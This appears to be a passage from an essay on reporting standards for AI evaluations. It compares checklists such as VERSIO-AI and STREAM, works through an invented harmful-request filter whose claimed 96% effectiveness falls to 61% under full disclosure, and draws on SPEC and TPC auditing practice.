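|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | People who build or audit tests for agents | Whether the tasks and grading are valid | Published 2025, voluntary |
| VERSIO-AI | Authors, journals and funders of academic evaluations | Which model the authors tested, and how | Candidate version 1.2, voluntary |
| STREAM | AI developers | Reports of chemical and biological evaluations | Published 2025, voluntary |
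| NIST guidance | Organisations that run automated benchmarks | Choosing, running and reporting benchmarks | Draft issued January 2026, voluntary |

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues (2025), assesses the benchmark itself. It covers task validity, meaning that an agent should pass only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity, meaning that a pass should show the agent really completed the task. Buchanan and colleagues built on it when they repaired Terminal-Bench, though they found a few defect labels tied to likely repairs more useful than broad judgements of validity. A check before release can't catch every defect, because some of the Terminal-Bench tasks broke only later, when something outside the benchmark changed.

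Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, in *Frontier Lag*. Medical journals already have reporting standards for AI, including one for language models with 19 main items and 50 sub-items. But Gringras and Salahshoor argue that these standards miss the most common kind of evaluation, in which researchers try an existing model on a practical task. They want editors and reviewers to enforce the checklist, and funders to make grants conditional on disclosure and pay for access to better models. Unlike the other proposals, the checklist comes with a tool that lets readers look up a paper and see how far the models it tested were behind the best.

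STREAM is for the reports that developers publish with new models. Developers who follow it state what they tested, how they tested it, and how the results affected their decisions. It includes a three-page template. The broader guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, covers automated benchmarks of language models in general.

These proposals might not cover a developer's announcement of a new filter against hacking requests. VERSIO-AI is for capability evaluations, STREAM starts with chemistry and biology, and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist is mainly about whether the benchmark works.

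### Eleven items to report

Suppose a developer claims that its new filter "stops 96% of harmful requests". The last column of the table shows what a full report on this filter might contain.

| Item | Error it exposes | Disclosure or re-run? | The invented filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and test date | Outdated model, or not the one on sale | Disclosure; re-run if the version changed | Tested in March; a newer version went on sale in May |
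| Comparator's settings | Untuned rival | Re-run if nobody tuned it | Rival filter left on its defaults |
| Budget for each side | Gain from extra attempts or tokens | Re-run if the budgets differ | One attempt per request, with and without the filter |
| Text the filter reads | Filter sees a plainer request than users send | Re-run if the text was wrong | The request as sent |
| Number of runs and spread | Luck | Disclosure; more runs for small differences | One run, standard error 1 point |
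| Variants tried | Best of many | Disclosure; fresh test to measure the effect | Six settings, best one published |
| Excluded tasks | Selective reporting | Disclosure gives the limits | 20 of 400 requests, which crashed the filter |
| Result without the mitigation | Credit for the model's own refusals | Re-run if nobody measured it | 38 harmful answers in 380, against 15 with the filter |
| Harmless requests refused | Hidden cost | Re-run if nobody measured it | 30 in 1,000 without the filter, 90 with it |
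| Adapted attacks | Weak attacks | Re-run | None tried |
| Cases used to build the filter | Fitting the test | Disclosure; re-run on new cases if they overlap | Some overlap with the test |

The 96% comes from 15 harmful answers to 380 requests with the filter, a rate of 3.9%. But the model alone gave only 38 harmful answers to the same requests, so the filter prevented 23, or 61% of them. It also turned away 60 more of every 1,000 harmless requests than the model did alone. If all 20 excluded requests had produced harmful answers, the rate with the filter would be 35 in 400, or 8.8%.

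Choosing the best of six settings adds a smaller doubt. If all six were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would look about 1.3 standard errors better than it is, which here is 1.3 points. The actual bias is probably smaller because all six were tested on the same requests.

The developer already had every number in these calculations, so disclosing them was enough to lower the figure from 96% to 61%. Disclosure can't show how well the filter works against adapted attacks or how well the rival performs when tuned. Nobody has measured either, so both require new tests.

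The same is true of the newer model version. SPEC has a rule for a similar case. If a company tests a machine before it goes on sale and learns that the finished product is more than 1.75% slower overall, it has to publish a new result. AI developers could adopt the rule with a larger margin, because for an agent that scores 50%, a 1.75% drop is less than one percentage point, which is within ordinary run-to-run variation.

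### Whether rules change what people do

Heiser put his list of benchmarking crimes online in 2010, but flaws were just as common in security papers from 2015 as in those from 2010. Van der Kouwe and colleagues conclude that the list had "insufficient impact" on their field. This is weak evidence against rules in general, because nobody had to follow Heiser's list, many authors may never have seen it, and the sample was small. But it does suggest that publishing a list isn't enough, particularly since many of the common flaws take little effort to fix. Van der Kouwe and colleagues point to the pressure to publish and to the fact that careful evaluation isn't always the most rewarding use of researchers' time, and they call for a coordinated effort by the whole field.

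Voluntary disclosure by AI companies doesn't look promising either. *Frontier Lag* cites the 2026 AI Index, which reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases.

SPEC marked the results that relied on Intel's optimisation and refused new ones. Its disclosure rules must have made this much easier, because each result lists the compiler version. The rule against such optimisations was already in force when companies published those results, so it hadn't deterred them, but it allowed SPEC to correct the record afterwards.

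The 2026 rules make violations easier to prove. A method now counts as a forbidden "benchmark special" if, for example, it recognises a SPEC program by name or contains part of its source code. A company can defend a method by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written, real program by more than 1.75%, based on the medians of ten runs with and without the method. Requiring only one program is lenient, but the test is objective and anyone with the software can repeat it. An AI developer accused of tuning for a benchmark could likewise show that its changes help on tasks from an unrelated source.

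### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Following SPEC's rules takes fairly little time and money. In an example from SPEC, a full run with base and peak takes 5.4 to 9.4 hours per suite on a 2019 machine. A new licence costs $3,000 but is free for universities. TPC charges members $1,250 and non-members $2,500 to file a result on one of its main benchmarks, on top of the auditor's fee.

Thorough elicitation takes far more work, and can occupy skilled people for weeks. It would be unreasonable to require it for every published score, but reasonable to require it for a claim that a developer relies on when deciding to release a model. SPEC makes a similar allowance for academics, who may depart from its rules if they say how and put "estimated" or "est." next to each number, not in a footnote. AI researchers who have the resources for only one run in one harness could label their scores the same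 way.

Secrecy is a more serious objection. Publishing the questions from a test of bioweapons knowledge, or the attacks that got past a filter, could help the people the test is meant to guard against. But most items in the table reveal neither. A developer can safely publish the number of runs, the budgets, the exclusions and the result measured without the filter. An outside reviewer could check the rest, as TPC's auditors do when they examine confidential material, keep it confidential and publish a letter about whether the result complies. Readers would then have to trust the reviewer. MLPerf's discussions are confidential too, so outsiders don't learn which objections competitors raised or why the committee rejected them.

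A developer could also complete a checklist without telling readers anything useful, for example by writing "we used state-of-the-art elicitation". Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that VERSIO-AI can assess only what authors report. SPEC partly avoids this problem by requiring testers to supply a configuration file from which someone else can build all the programs in one go. The equivalent for an AI evaluation would be the harness code, the prompts and the records of each attempt. Even these wouldn't reveal attempts the developer withheld, which is a reason to have auditors with access to internal records.

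Those auditors would have to examine the evaluation methods, because if they checked only whether a company follows its own procedures, they could approve a hacking test whose budget was far too small. An auditor who depends on a client for future work also has a reason to be lenient. If AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do under TPC's rules, the audits will therefore need something like TPC's certification of auditors and a way for others to challenge the results.
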